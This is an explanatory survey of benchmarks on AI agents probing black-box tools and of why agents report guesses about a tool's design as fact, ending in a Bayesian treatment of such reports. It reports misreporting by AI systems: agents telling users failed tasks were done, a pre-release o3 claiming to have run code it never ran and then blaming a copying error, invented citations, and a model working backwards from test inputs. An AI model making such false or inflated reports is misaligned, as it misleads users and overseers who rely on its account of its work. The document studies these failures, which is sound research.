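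### Planning queries in ORACLE

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a larger and more varied set of black boxes in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*. Their benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 environments of six types, of which they classed 51 as easy and 45 as hard.

| Hidden mechanism | What the model can do | How the researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
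| Algorithm | Choose inputs and see the values of variables at set points in the code | Predict those values for new inputs |
| Circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | Set the input bits and see the output of every gate | Predict the gates' outputs for new bits |
| Mechanical system | Choose a time and see where each object is | Predict positions at new times |
| Cipher | Submit text and see it encrypted | Encrypt new text |
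| Puzzle | Make moves and see the results | Find the hidden answer |
| Opponent in a game | Play against it | Points won, as a share of the best possible |

These are mostly prediction scores, and none of the six tasks requires the model to describe the mechanism. The first two tasks also show the model some of the box's internal activity, such as each gate's output, which a hosted tool's interface would normally hide.

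The researchers tried 32 models and kept the 19 that passed a qualifying test. With 10 exploration turns and one attempt at each test question, OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six tasks. Its average accuracy was above 70% on most of the easy sets and about 40% on most of the hard ones.

More exploration helped with only some tasks. When the researchers allowed 20 turns and two attempts per question, average accuracy rose by over 10% on algorithms, circuits and puzzles, but barely changed on mechanical systems, ciphers and games. For mechanical systems, the researchers mainly blame poor calculation. A model might therefore have recognised a pendulum but miscalculated its position, and a prediction score would not show that it had recognised the mechanism.

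For ciphers and games, they blame poor planning. They tested this on circuits and ciphers with three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini). In one version, the model received the reply to each query before choosing the next, and in the other it had to choose all its queries before receiving any replies. A good investigator should do better with immediate replies, but the three models scored about the same in both versions.

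o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored zero on a task after choosing queries that revealed little about the mechanism. For a circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, working along the row. This shows little about how inputs act in combination, and ten turns can cover only a small fraction of the 256 possible settings. For a zigzag cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted single letters such as "a" and "b" and a few short words. Such a cipher normally rearranges letters without changing them, so a one-letter message comes back unchanged and gives no information about the order.

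Similar scores in the two versions could mean that the models can't adapt, or that ten well-chosen fixed queries are nearly as good as ten adaptive ones for these boxes. But the examples suggest that the models' queries were not well chosen, and the researchers saw no model that consistently adapted its plan to the replies.

If agents are weak at planning experiments, another program could do the planning. In *Model Discovery Agent*, a method from August 2026, a language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) only proposes possible structures for the hidden system, and a Bayesian procedure chooses the experiments.

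### High scores on BBQ-Bench

ORACLE appeared in 2026, but the models it tests date from 2025 or earlier. BBQ-Bench, by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, includes some slightly newer models. It has 20 hidden functions, ten on numbers and ten on strings. An easy function checks whether a number is above 58. A harder one counts the letters in a string that come later in the alphabet than all their neighbours.

In each round, the model sends a batch of queries, updates its notes and predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs. It can also run Python code. If every prediction is right, the function counts as solved. Otherwise the model gets another round, with a maximum of 20 rounds for strings and 30 for numbers.

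Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks. It and GPT-5.1 did better than the human baseline, set by 12 first-year MIT students, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse. Scores had risen quickly over the previous six months, so GPT-4o's plateau may no longer apply.

The students wrote down what they thought each function was, while the models only had to predict outputs, so their scores are not fully comparable.

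The models could also learn from the test inputs. One function returned 1 if a string contained "ab". After making its own queries, GPT-5.1's main hypothesis was still about repeated letters. It switched to the correct rule when it saw the test inputs, many of which contained "ab". Wu and colleagues conclude that it must have worked backwards from the test. They suggest that future versions of the test could ask models to write out the function as code or text.

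The best results also relied on good guesses about the type of function. Gemini 3 Pro identified 3*a* − 10*b* + 5*c* with only three queries. Three queries are enough to calculate the three coefficients if the function is a weighted sum with no constant term, but they can't rule out a function that behaves differently on other inputs. Guessing a weighted sum was sensible because people who design test functions prefer simple formulas.

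When models failed, it was often because they settled on a hypothesis too early. For example, one function moved the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward by one place in the alphabet, the second lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings that were already in alphabetical order and wrongly concluded that a letter's position in the string determined how far it moved.

| Input | True rule | GPT-4.1's rule |
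|---|---|---|
| abc | bdf | bdf |
| cba | fdb | ddd |

The two rules always agree on sorted strings, so each new query seemed to support the wrong one. GPT-4.1 didn't try an unsorted string until its 19th query. The reply contradicted its rule, but GPT-4.1 failed to detect the contradiction. GPT-5.1 had a similar problem with the function that compares neighbouring letters. It concluded early on that only the pattern of repeated letters mattered, so it mostly tried strings of As and Bs. After 100 queries it still had the wrong hypothesis.

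The agent that tested the shop's search tool could have made the same mistake. If it had believed from the start that the tool used embeddings, it might have tried one synonym after another. A tool with a synonym list would have passed most of those tests too.

More data even seemed to make GPT-4.1 worse at the letter-moving function. When it saw only the initial examples, it guessed the rule in 13 of 200 attempts (6.5%). The researchers then ran ten trials in which it could make up to 50 queries but could not carry its notes forward, so that an old wrong idea would not persist. It guessed correctly in one of 219 rounds, and that round came before it had made any queries. Wu and colleagues think it was distracted by patterns that do not generalise. Making many queries is therefore not in itself a reason to trust an agent's conclusion, although this result may not be typical because the 219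 rounds come from only ten trials, on one function and with one older model.

### Rebuilding game-playing programs

The hidden mechanisms in *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) are closer to real software. They are 75 programs that play five different games. Language models wrote them for earlier tournaments, and they range from 29 to 443 lines of code. The agent watches a hidden program play against various opponents. It can also write its own opponents, called probes, to steer the program into informative situations. The agent then submits a program meant to make the same moves.

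There are five rounds, and the agent can write up to five probes in each. The score is based on how far the submitted program's actions differ from the hidden program's in games the agent has not seen. This distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1. In poker, for example, a bet of 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small difference, while folding counts as a large one. The score compares the agent's best version with the simple starter program that it begins from:

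Δ = 1 − *D*(best) / *D*(starter)

GPT-5 closed 71.9% of the gap, roughly equivalent to reducing the starter's average distance from 0.50 to 0.14. The lowest score among the twelve models was 33.8%. Exact matches were rare, and no model closed at least 99% of the gap for more than seven of the 75 programs.

The score uses the best round rather than the last, and depending on the model, 16% to 55% of final versions were worse than an earlier one. On the other hand, the standard set-up gave agents only basic software. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's coding program, Codex, and reasoned for longer, its average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

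Probes helped less than one might expect. Of four models tested with and without them, DeepSeek v4 Pro improved most, by 0.052 in average distance. GPT-5 improved by 0.013, and the other two hardly changed. Stronger models wrote more useful probes. For a snake game, GPT-5 wrote a careful opponent that would survive long enough to show how the hidden program behaved in many situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. These results fit ORACLE's finding that models have trouble designing experiments.

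RevengeBench measures behaviour, although the agent's answer is a program. GPT-5 proposed that one snake program rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves when two options are equally good. This implies that the program has a safety filter, a distance calculation and a rule for ties, but a program that rated every move with a single formula might play in much the same way. The researchers checked the moves but not whether the hidden code has the parts GPT-5 described. They acknowledge that different programs may behave almost identically in a limited number of games.

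A program can score fairly well without any investigation of the target, because programs written for the same game can be very alike. As a baseline, the researchers measured how closely other programs picked at random from the same collection matched the target. Their distance averaged 0.35 over the five games, much worse than GPT-5's 0.15. But in RoboCode, a game of robot tanks, the randomly chosen programs had a distance of 0.10. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 0.08, while the three other models in that comparison did worse, at 0.16 to 0.19.

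The reconstructions were still useful. In another experiment, models wrote programs to beat a hidden opponent. They won more often with the reconstructed code than with only the rules of the game, and most often with the opponent's real code. Whether the reconstruction had the right parts made little difference for this purpose.

### Using a tool better without learning how it works

Agents can also get better at using a tool while misunderstanding it. Hallinan and colleagues had agents use poorly documented tools, then had GPT-5 review the results and rewrite the tools' descriptions. They measured task success, which is distinct from both prediction and description.

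In one set of four chess tools, each tool played strongly in one phase of the game and at random in the others. Before GPT-5 rewrote the tools' descriptions, it chose the right tool on 23.5% of turns, about the same as guessing. Afterwards, it chose the right one on 40.1%, and its playing strength rose from 728 to 1020 Elo. With correct descriptions, it chose the right tool on 64.4% of turns and reached 1411 Elo.

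Yet in this set, GPT-5 described the opening tool as suited to endgames. It matched each of the other three, at least roughly, to the right phase. But none of its four descriptions mentions that the tool counts pieces or plays random moves outside its phase.

In another set, the three tools were the same chess engine, Stockfish, at different strengths. GPT-5 described them as having different styles:

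| Actual setting | GPT-5's description, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1200 Elo | Spots immediate captures and threats; takes risks |
| 1800 Elo | Builds pressure with forcing moves; weaker in quiet positions |
| 2400 Elo | Defends and stabilises; avoids sharp attacks |

The tools differ only in their strength setting, and these descriptions don't identify the strongest one. They could be partly accurate, since an engine may well play differently at a lower strength. Even so, GPT-5's playing strength rose from 1572 to 1756 Elo when it used them. With the correct descriptions, it chose the strongest tool every time and reached 2341.

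Hallinan and colleagues' results for ordinary functions, such as looking up the weather, also show a difference between using a tool well and describing it accurately. The researchers hid each function's real name, documentation and parameters. GPT-5 completed 80% of tasks with descriptions from their method, compared with 44% with descriptions from the earlier method that tests each tool separately. But their method's descriptions were slightly less similar in meaning to the correct documentation (0.44 compared with 0.51). This measure is crude, because it compares embeddings of the texts and does not check individual facts. Still, an agent's success with a tool does not show that its description of the tool is accurate.

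Few of these benchmarks check the agent's description separately from its result. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), which tests newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, includes a task, Model Auditor, with separate criteria for whether the agent discovered the rules. One criterion is whether it found that a component with two inputs feeds a shared hidden state. An agent could predict many of the outputs without discovering this feature of the system's architecture.

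### How similar are these boxes to real tools?

Most of these boxes are easier to investigate than a hosted search service, whose results can vary from one call to the next. Geng and colleagues' boxes always return the same output for the same query, though the researchers acknowledge that real data are rarely so clean. Rahmani and colleagues' programs do not change during the test and are not designed to hide their strategy.

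In the experiments, the agent also knows what sort of thing it is looking for. In Geng and colleagues' equation task, the model has the formula and must find only a few numbers. In ORACLE, it knows that the box is a circuit or a cipher. The agent using the shop's search tool does not know what kind of design the tool has.

In these studies, the agent's only task is also usually to find the mechanism or learn to beat it. An agent working for a customer who wants a sofa uses most of its 40 queries to find one, and it may never try the query that would distinguish between two possible designs of the tool.

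All this suggests that agents will learn less about a real tool's design by testing it than they learn about these boxes. The main reason for doubt is that models are improving. Most of the figures here come from models released in 2025 or the first half of 2026, and the best model on BBQ-Bench was already close to the maximum. A newer agent may plan its queries much better and so learn more about how a tool behaves, but better planning cannot distinguish designs that return the same outputs.

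An agent's guess about a real tool may be right more often than these experiments suggest. Many of the hidden rules in the experiments are arbitrary, such as moving the third-lowest letter forward by three places, so general knowledge is of limited help. Real tools usually follow common designs, and their names, documentation and error messages offer clues. In ProgramBench, the models had even seen the programs' source code in training.

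Testing is likely to reveal less about a real tool than about a test box, while prior knowledge is likely to help more. To measure the contributions of testing and prior knowledge separately, researchers could build tools that look ordinary from the outside, give some of them unusual internal designs, and score the components that agents name. If agents described the ordinary tools correctly but gave the same description of the unusual ones, their accuracy would come from prior knowledge.

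## Why do agents state guesses about a tool as if they knew?

The agent with the shop's search tool wrote that the tool "combines keyword and embedding retrieval with a reranker", although the results of its 40 queries fit at least four designs. It could have written that the tool "may use embeddings, though a synonym list would explain the same results". Several things make an agent more likely to state a guess as fact: what the model learned in training, how agents store their notes, how developers score models, and which queries the agent sends. The evidence is fairly good for the effects of training data and choice of queries, and weaker for scoring.

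### Familiar designs

A language model learns to predict text, and technical writing describes some designs much more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of every ten search tools in the training data combine keywords, embeddings and a reranker, and the other four use the rival designs. All of these designs fit the agent's results, so the chance that the tool uses the common one is still six in ten, which justifies saying that it "probably" does. But a model that simply writes the most likely description will name the common design without mentioning the others.

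*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a common association conflicts with the prompt. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk" because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

The researchers also built a test with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a biography that fits both, plus one fact that rules out one of them. Across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the model had only the names to choose from. Many of the errors came from models that did not use knowledge they had, since they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

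On 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions were designed to have a tempting wrong answer, so error rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. The models still usually answered correctly, which suggests that a clear statement in the prompt can often overcome a common association. An agent testing a tool rarely gets such a statement. For example, if a search tool has no reranker, its replies don't include that fact.

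Hu and colleagues also present a theorem in which the more frequent of two associations wins if the prompt does not change the balance between them. This conclusion follows mostly from that assumption about the prompt, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Expectations from earlier calls

An agent can also form expectations from its own use of a tool. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar has a field called `attendees` that the other calls `guests`. An agent completed a task on one version, then a similar task on the same version or the other, without being told of any change. The table shows how often six models succeeded at the second task.

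| What the documentation gives | No earlier task | Earlier task, same version | Earlier task, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range of a value, such as 1 to 4 | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Everything | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Agents with out-of-date experience often wrote `attendees` even when the tool definition they were given listed `guests`. The calendar accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

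Experience also changed what the agents looked up and how they justified their calls. Agents with an earlier task searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. They referred to that task about as often when it was out of date as when it was still valid. One model, MiniMax-M3, wrote, "I already know from the previous request that the highest priority is 'urgent'". A reader could therefore infer from "I already know" that the agent had used the tool before, but not that the tool still worked that way.

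The services in this study accept faulty calls silently, which makes mistakes hard to notice. This also happens in production, where a test cited by Xu and colleagues found that four of five endpoints ignored an undeclared parameter without returning an error. Checking the stored result after each write fixed the problem but took more than twice as many model calls.

### How a guess loses its "probably"

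The wording of an agent's report rarely shows where its claims came from, and the agent itself may lose track. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes testing agents for "source integrity", the ability to distinguish supplied, retrieved, inferred and generated content.

Models can distinguish words they generated from words they read fairly well while the original text is still in their context (the text they can currently see). *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this ability. All the models recognised every word they had generated, since those words were still in context. For words they had read, the reliable estimates of accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.7%, excluding cases where the model had misread the word. With those cases included, one small model's accuracy fell to 47.9%, about the level of chance.

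On a long task, the original text does not stay in view. When the context fills up, the agent's software typically replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. An agent's notes on the search tool might change like this:

1. Log: "'sofa' returns pages with 'couch'. Maybe embeddings, or a synonym list. Not checked."
2. Summary: "Search tool uses embeddings to match synonyms."
3. Final report: "The tool combines keyword and embedding retrieval."

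By the third step, the agent no longer has the note saying it never checked its guess. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) argues that memory systems remove hedges by design. They aim to keep content in fewer words, and that aim doesn't require them to record how well supported the content is, so a "maybe" looks like padding. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that summaries tend to lose exact values, edge cases and exceptions first. Those are often the most useful observations about how a tool is built, because an odd result may be the only one that conflicts with the usual design.

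*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of 35 runs, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary when it took that action. This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the failures, because agents presumably follow summary entries in successful runs too. The study also notes that an agent working from a summary cannot tell which entries the environment established and which the summariser inferred. The developers of the agent Hermes put a notice before each summary telling the agent to treat the summary as background.

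Labelling each claim with its source would help a human reader, but might not change what the agent does. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the more reliable of two sources 99–100% of the time. Yet swapping the two sources' track records changed the models' final choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that were about as good at recognising the better source changed their choices much more.

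### Does scoring reward a confident guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces false statements to both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only know them if it has seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A tool's internal settings can be just as arbitrary. Nothing about a weather service implies that it keeps a forecast for ten minutes rather than fifteen, and if the service is private, its settings may not appear in the training data at all.

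The second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the researchers argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

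*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. Under ordinary scoring, an agent that is 60% sure the search tool has a reranker earns 0.6 points on average by saying it has one. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, and the guess earns 0.2 points on average. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points and the guess loses 3 points on average, so the agent should say that it doesn't know.

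Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

This argument applies only indirectly to an agent's remarks about its tools. One of the nine benchmarks is SWE-bench, where an agent repairs software and scores a point if the repaired code passes the tests. The agent's comments on how a tool works don't affect its score. The incentive could affect those comments only if a habit of confident answering carried over from questions that developers do score. Human ratings may have a more direct effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models developers train on those ratings learn the same preference.

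*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining, because it only computes the next token. On this view, rewards can change the style of what a model writes but cannot stop it from making things up. The premise seems right, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. Even if rewards changed only style, they could affect whether an agent writes "uses a reranker" or "may use a reranker", since the two differ in little else.

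*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every language model will make false statements on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a simple program could avoid them by looking up answers to a fixed set of questions, doing arithmetic with a calculator, and answering "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would not be very useful, but it shows that a system doesn't have to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

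The most direct test of the incentive account gave a mixed result. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before the second stage to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the later versions, but not in the base models. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced.

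However, Naboulsi had preregistered a more specific prediction, that the increase would be largest where inventing a citation was most tempting, and it failed. The later versions may instead be better at following instructions, including an instruction to provide citations they don't have. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive account is possible but unproven, and that settling it would require changing the reward during training.

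### Tests that favour the current guess

An agent can also become too sure of a design by testing it in the wrong way. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in people in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers had to increase.

Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both get a yes, but they would also get one under many other rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake, because it gets a yes despite breaking the suspected rule. Of the 29 participants, only six gave the right rule at their first attempt, although 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current rule for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

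In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar task with a wider range of rules and up to 45 turns. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that proposed more rule-breaking triples tended to succeed more often. Reasoning at length before answering also raised success, but not by making the tests more critical. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of rule-breaking to fitting triples fell from 1:2 to about 1:7.

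The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to take one property of its last triple and reverse it. Dual-Goal asks it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. These are average success rates, worked out from the published results for each model:

| | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
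|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reason first | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

So better instructions can help, but Dual-Goal made the second group worse on average.

Testing cases that fit the current guess can be useful. Such a test can refute a guess that is too broad, as later psychologists pointed out and Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent thinks a search tool matches all synonyms, trying a rare synonym is a good test, even though the agent expects it to work. The problem in Wason's task is that the guess is usually too narrow.

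A well-chosen test doesn't help if the agent ignores the result. In a study published in April 2026, researchers annotated 619 runs in which agents worked on problems such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the runs and made claims without any support in 53%. They changed their output successfully in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time. None of the three underlying models had been trained to reason at length, so newer agents may do better.

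A one-sided series of tests also gives the agent something to cite, since "confirmed in 40 queries" sounds like strong support.

### Tests that never took place

Sometimes an agent mentions tests that its answer shows no sign of, as GPT-4o did in Geng and colleagues' equation task. The best-known case involves OpenAI's o3. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version and published the results in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (April 2025).

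The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number and claimed to have checked that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, the model blamed a copying error instead of admitting that it had run no code. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than OpenAI's other models did.

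The missing tool may be part of the explanation. OpenAI (2025) says in the system card for o3 that the model can use Python and browse the web, so a claim to have run code could well be true in the released product. A model trained to work with tools may still report its work as if it had them after they are taken away.

Transluce suggested other causes, including training that rewards correct final answers. It also noted that OpenAI's models do not keep their private reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asks "How did you get that number?", the model has the number and the question but no longer has the reasoning behind the number. The most likely continuation is a description of how a person would have worked it out.

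Some models also give confident answers about images that are missing. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said o3 had done this 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These are OpenAI's own figures for one kind of test, but they suggest that training can greatly reduce claims about things a model never saw.

Anthropic compared ways to make models more honest and got the best results from training on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty. The study looked at statements that a model believes to be false. An agent that mistakes its guess for an established fact is not lying in that sense, so these methods might help less.

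### Stated confidence on long tasks

A reader could ask the agent how sure it is. The answer would be useful if the agent were well calibrated, meaning that claims it is 70% sure of are right about 70% of the time. Researchers have mostly measured calibration for success at tasks.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult software repairs. After one agent wrote a repair, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it worked.

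| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely distinguished successful repairs from failed ones. Given one of each at random, the reviewer would give the success the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Estimates made before any code existed did slightly better on this measure, though the difference could be due to chance. For one repair that failed, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, while an agent that had seen the finished code estimated 82%.

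Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failed repairs that it rated at least 70% likely to work, from 72% to 45%. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad repairs, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Rescaling its original estimates improved its calibration more than asking it to look for bugs did. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for failed repairs than for successful ones, which would be an improvement if it holds up in larger samples.

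*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that agents were overconfident. Halfway through long tasks, their average confidence was 77%, but their actual success rate was 31%. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%. Agents can also be underconfident. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude to estimate its chance of success three-quarters of the way through its repairs, its average estimate was 17%, below its true rate of 27%.

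Confidence estimates that are too high can still be informative if they are higher for successes than for failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all three methods it tested produced estimates that were inflated but useful for ranking cases. This result is more encouraging than those on software repairs, so the value of stated confidence probably depends on the task and the method.

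Researchers may also get better confidence estimates without relying on the agent's own statement. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) computed confidence from features of an agent's whole run and outperformed earlier methods on eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicted success from the model's internal activity, and did better than methods that used only its output. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters. If the result extends to larger ones, an agent's internal activity may contain information about its reliability that is missing from its wording. This second method requires access to the model's internals, which most users don't have.

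All these figures concern whether a task succeeded. An agent eventually gets feedback on many tasks, for instance when a program crashes, but it almost never finds out whether a tool has a reranker. There is therefore little reason to expect its claims about architecture to be better calibrated.

### People do this too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often misreport the basis of their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from general theories about what would be a sensible reason. An agent that explains a search result by describing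 a standard design for search tools may be doing something similar.

People also overrate their understanding of devices. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things like zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants rated their understanding lower after writing out step by step how some of them worked.

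That remedy might not work on a language model. A person who can't explain how a lock works gets stuck and notices the gap. A model can write a fluent, correct explanation of how rerankers work in general, whether or not this tool has one, so writing it may not expose any gap. Agents also differ from the shoppers, who were reporting on their own minds, where nobody could look up what had influenced them. An agent's calls normally leave a log, so a reader with access to it can check whether a test the agent mentions took place.

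## How much should an agent's description of a tool count as evidence?

An agent's statement about how a tool is built is evidence only if the agent would have been less likely to make it had it been false. If the agent would have written "combines keyword and embedding retrieval with a reranker" whatever was inside the search tool, a reader learns nothing from the sentence, however confident it sounds. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

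posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the odds.

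### What the 40 queries are worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all shop search tools have the combined design, 30% have a keyword index with synonym expansion, and 20% have embeddings with an exact-match boost. The agent finds that the tool matches synonyms and ranks product-code matches first. None of the designs guarantees these results, since a synonym list might lack "couch" and an engineer might set the boost too low. The likelihood column gives the probability that each design would produce both results.

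| Design | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and embeddings with a reranker | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Keywords with synonym expansion | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Embeddings with an exact-match boost | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by 0.71. The queries raised the probability of the agent's confident report from only 50% to 56%, so nearly all of its support came from the prior. Another 40 queries of the same kind would probably add little, since a synonym list would pass most of them too.

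The table also shows that some parts of the report are better supported than others. Two of the three designs have a keyword index, and their posteriors add up to 86%. Two have embeddings, and their posteriors add up to 70%. Only the combined design has a reranker, so the probability of a reranker is 56%. An agent that reported only the keyword index would be making a smaller claim with much better support.

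These figures leave out the fourth design, a wrapper around another company's service. If wrappers make up a quarter of all such tools and produce the same results 70% of the time, and the shares of the other three designs shrink in proportion, the probability of the combined design falls to 42%. Posteriors depend on which designs the agent considers, and it gives a probability of zero to any design it has not thought of.

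### A reader who has only the report

If a reader sees the agent's sentence but not its queries, the only evidence is that the agent wrote the sentence. Suppose the agent says "combined" about 90% of the tools that have the combined design and about 70% of those that don't. The second figure is high because the rival designs usually give the same results and because models tend to name the most familiar design. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, so a reader who started at 50% confidence in the combined design also ends near 56%.

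The result depends heavily on how often the agent calls a tool combined when it isn't. In the next table, the agent always recognises 90% of combined tools, and the reader always starts with a 50% belief that the tool is combined.

| Agent says "combined" when it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
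| 1% | 90 | 99% |

A reader seldom knows this rate but can often guess it by asking what the agent would have written if the tool had used a synonym list. If the agent would probably have written the same sentence, the ratio is close to 1. Confident wording raises the ratio only if the agent uses it less often when wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found hardly any such difference on software repairs.

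### A reader who already has the results

Some readers have the agent's log, with all 40 queries and replies. For them, the report may add nothing at all. Let *D* be the results, *R* the report, and *A* the claim that the tool has the combined design. Then:

*P*(*A* | *D*, *R*) = *P*(*A* | *D*) × *P*(*R* | *A*, *D*) / *P*(*R* | *D*)

If the agent worked only from the results, it would write the same report after those results whatever the tool contained. *P*(*R* | *A*, *D*) then equals *P*(*R* | *D*), the fraction is 1, and what remains is:

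*P*(*A* | *D*, *R*) = *P*(*A* | *D*)

Philosophers say that the data "screen off" the report from the claim, using a term from Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). A reader who ignores this counts the same evidence twice. If the reader moves from 50% to 56% because of the results, and then applies the ratio of 1.29 for the report, they end up at 62%, although the report added no new information about the tool.

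There are two main exceptions. First, the agent may have noticed something in the results that the reader missed. Forty replies can contain hundreds of product pages, and the agent might have seen that the order of results follows a different pattern after the twentieth, as it could if a reranker had reordered a shortlist of 20. The equation holds only for a reader who has drawn every conclusion the data allow, and few readers have. But the agent can say where the pattern is, and the reader can then check those replies instead of taking the agent's word.

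The other exception is an agent whose training data included real knowledge of the tool, so that its description depends on more than the tool's results. This is plausible for a well-known open-source program such as jq, whose source code the ProgramBench models had seen, but much less plausible for one shop's private search tool. A reader can ask whether the code, or an engineer's account of it, was ever public, and whether the tool has changed since.

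### Three agents that agree

A reader who doubts one agent may ask two more. If all three said "combined" and their reports were independent given the true design, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Three ratios of 1.29 make about 2.1, which would raise the reader's probability that the design is combined from 50% to 68%. If the second and third agents would have said "combined" whenever the first did, right or wrong, the reader should stay at 56%, the probability after the first report.

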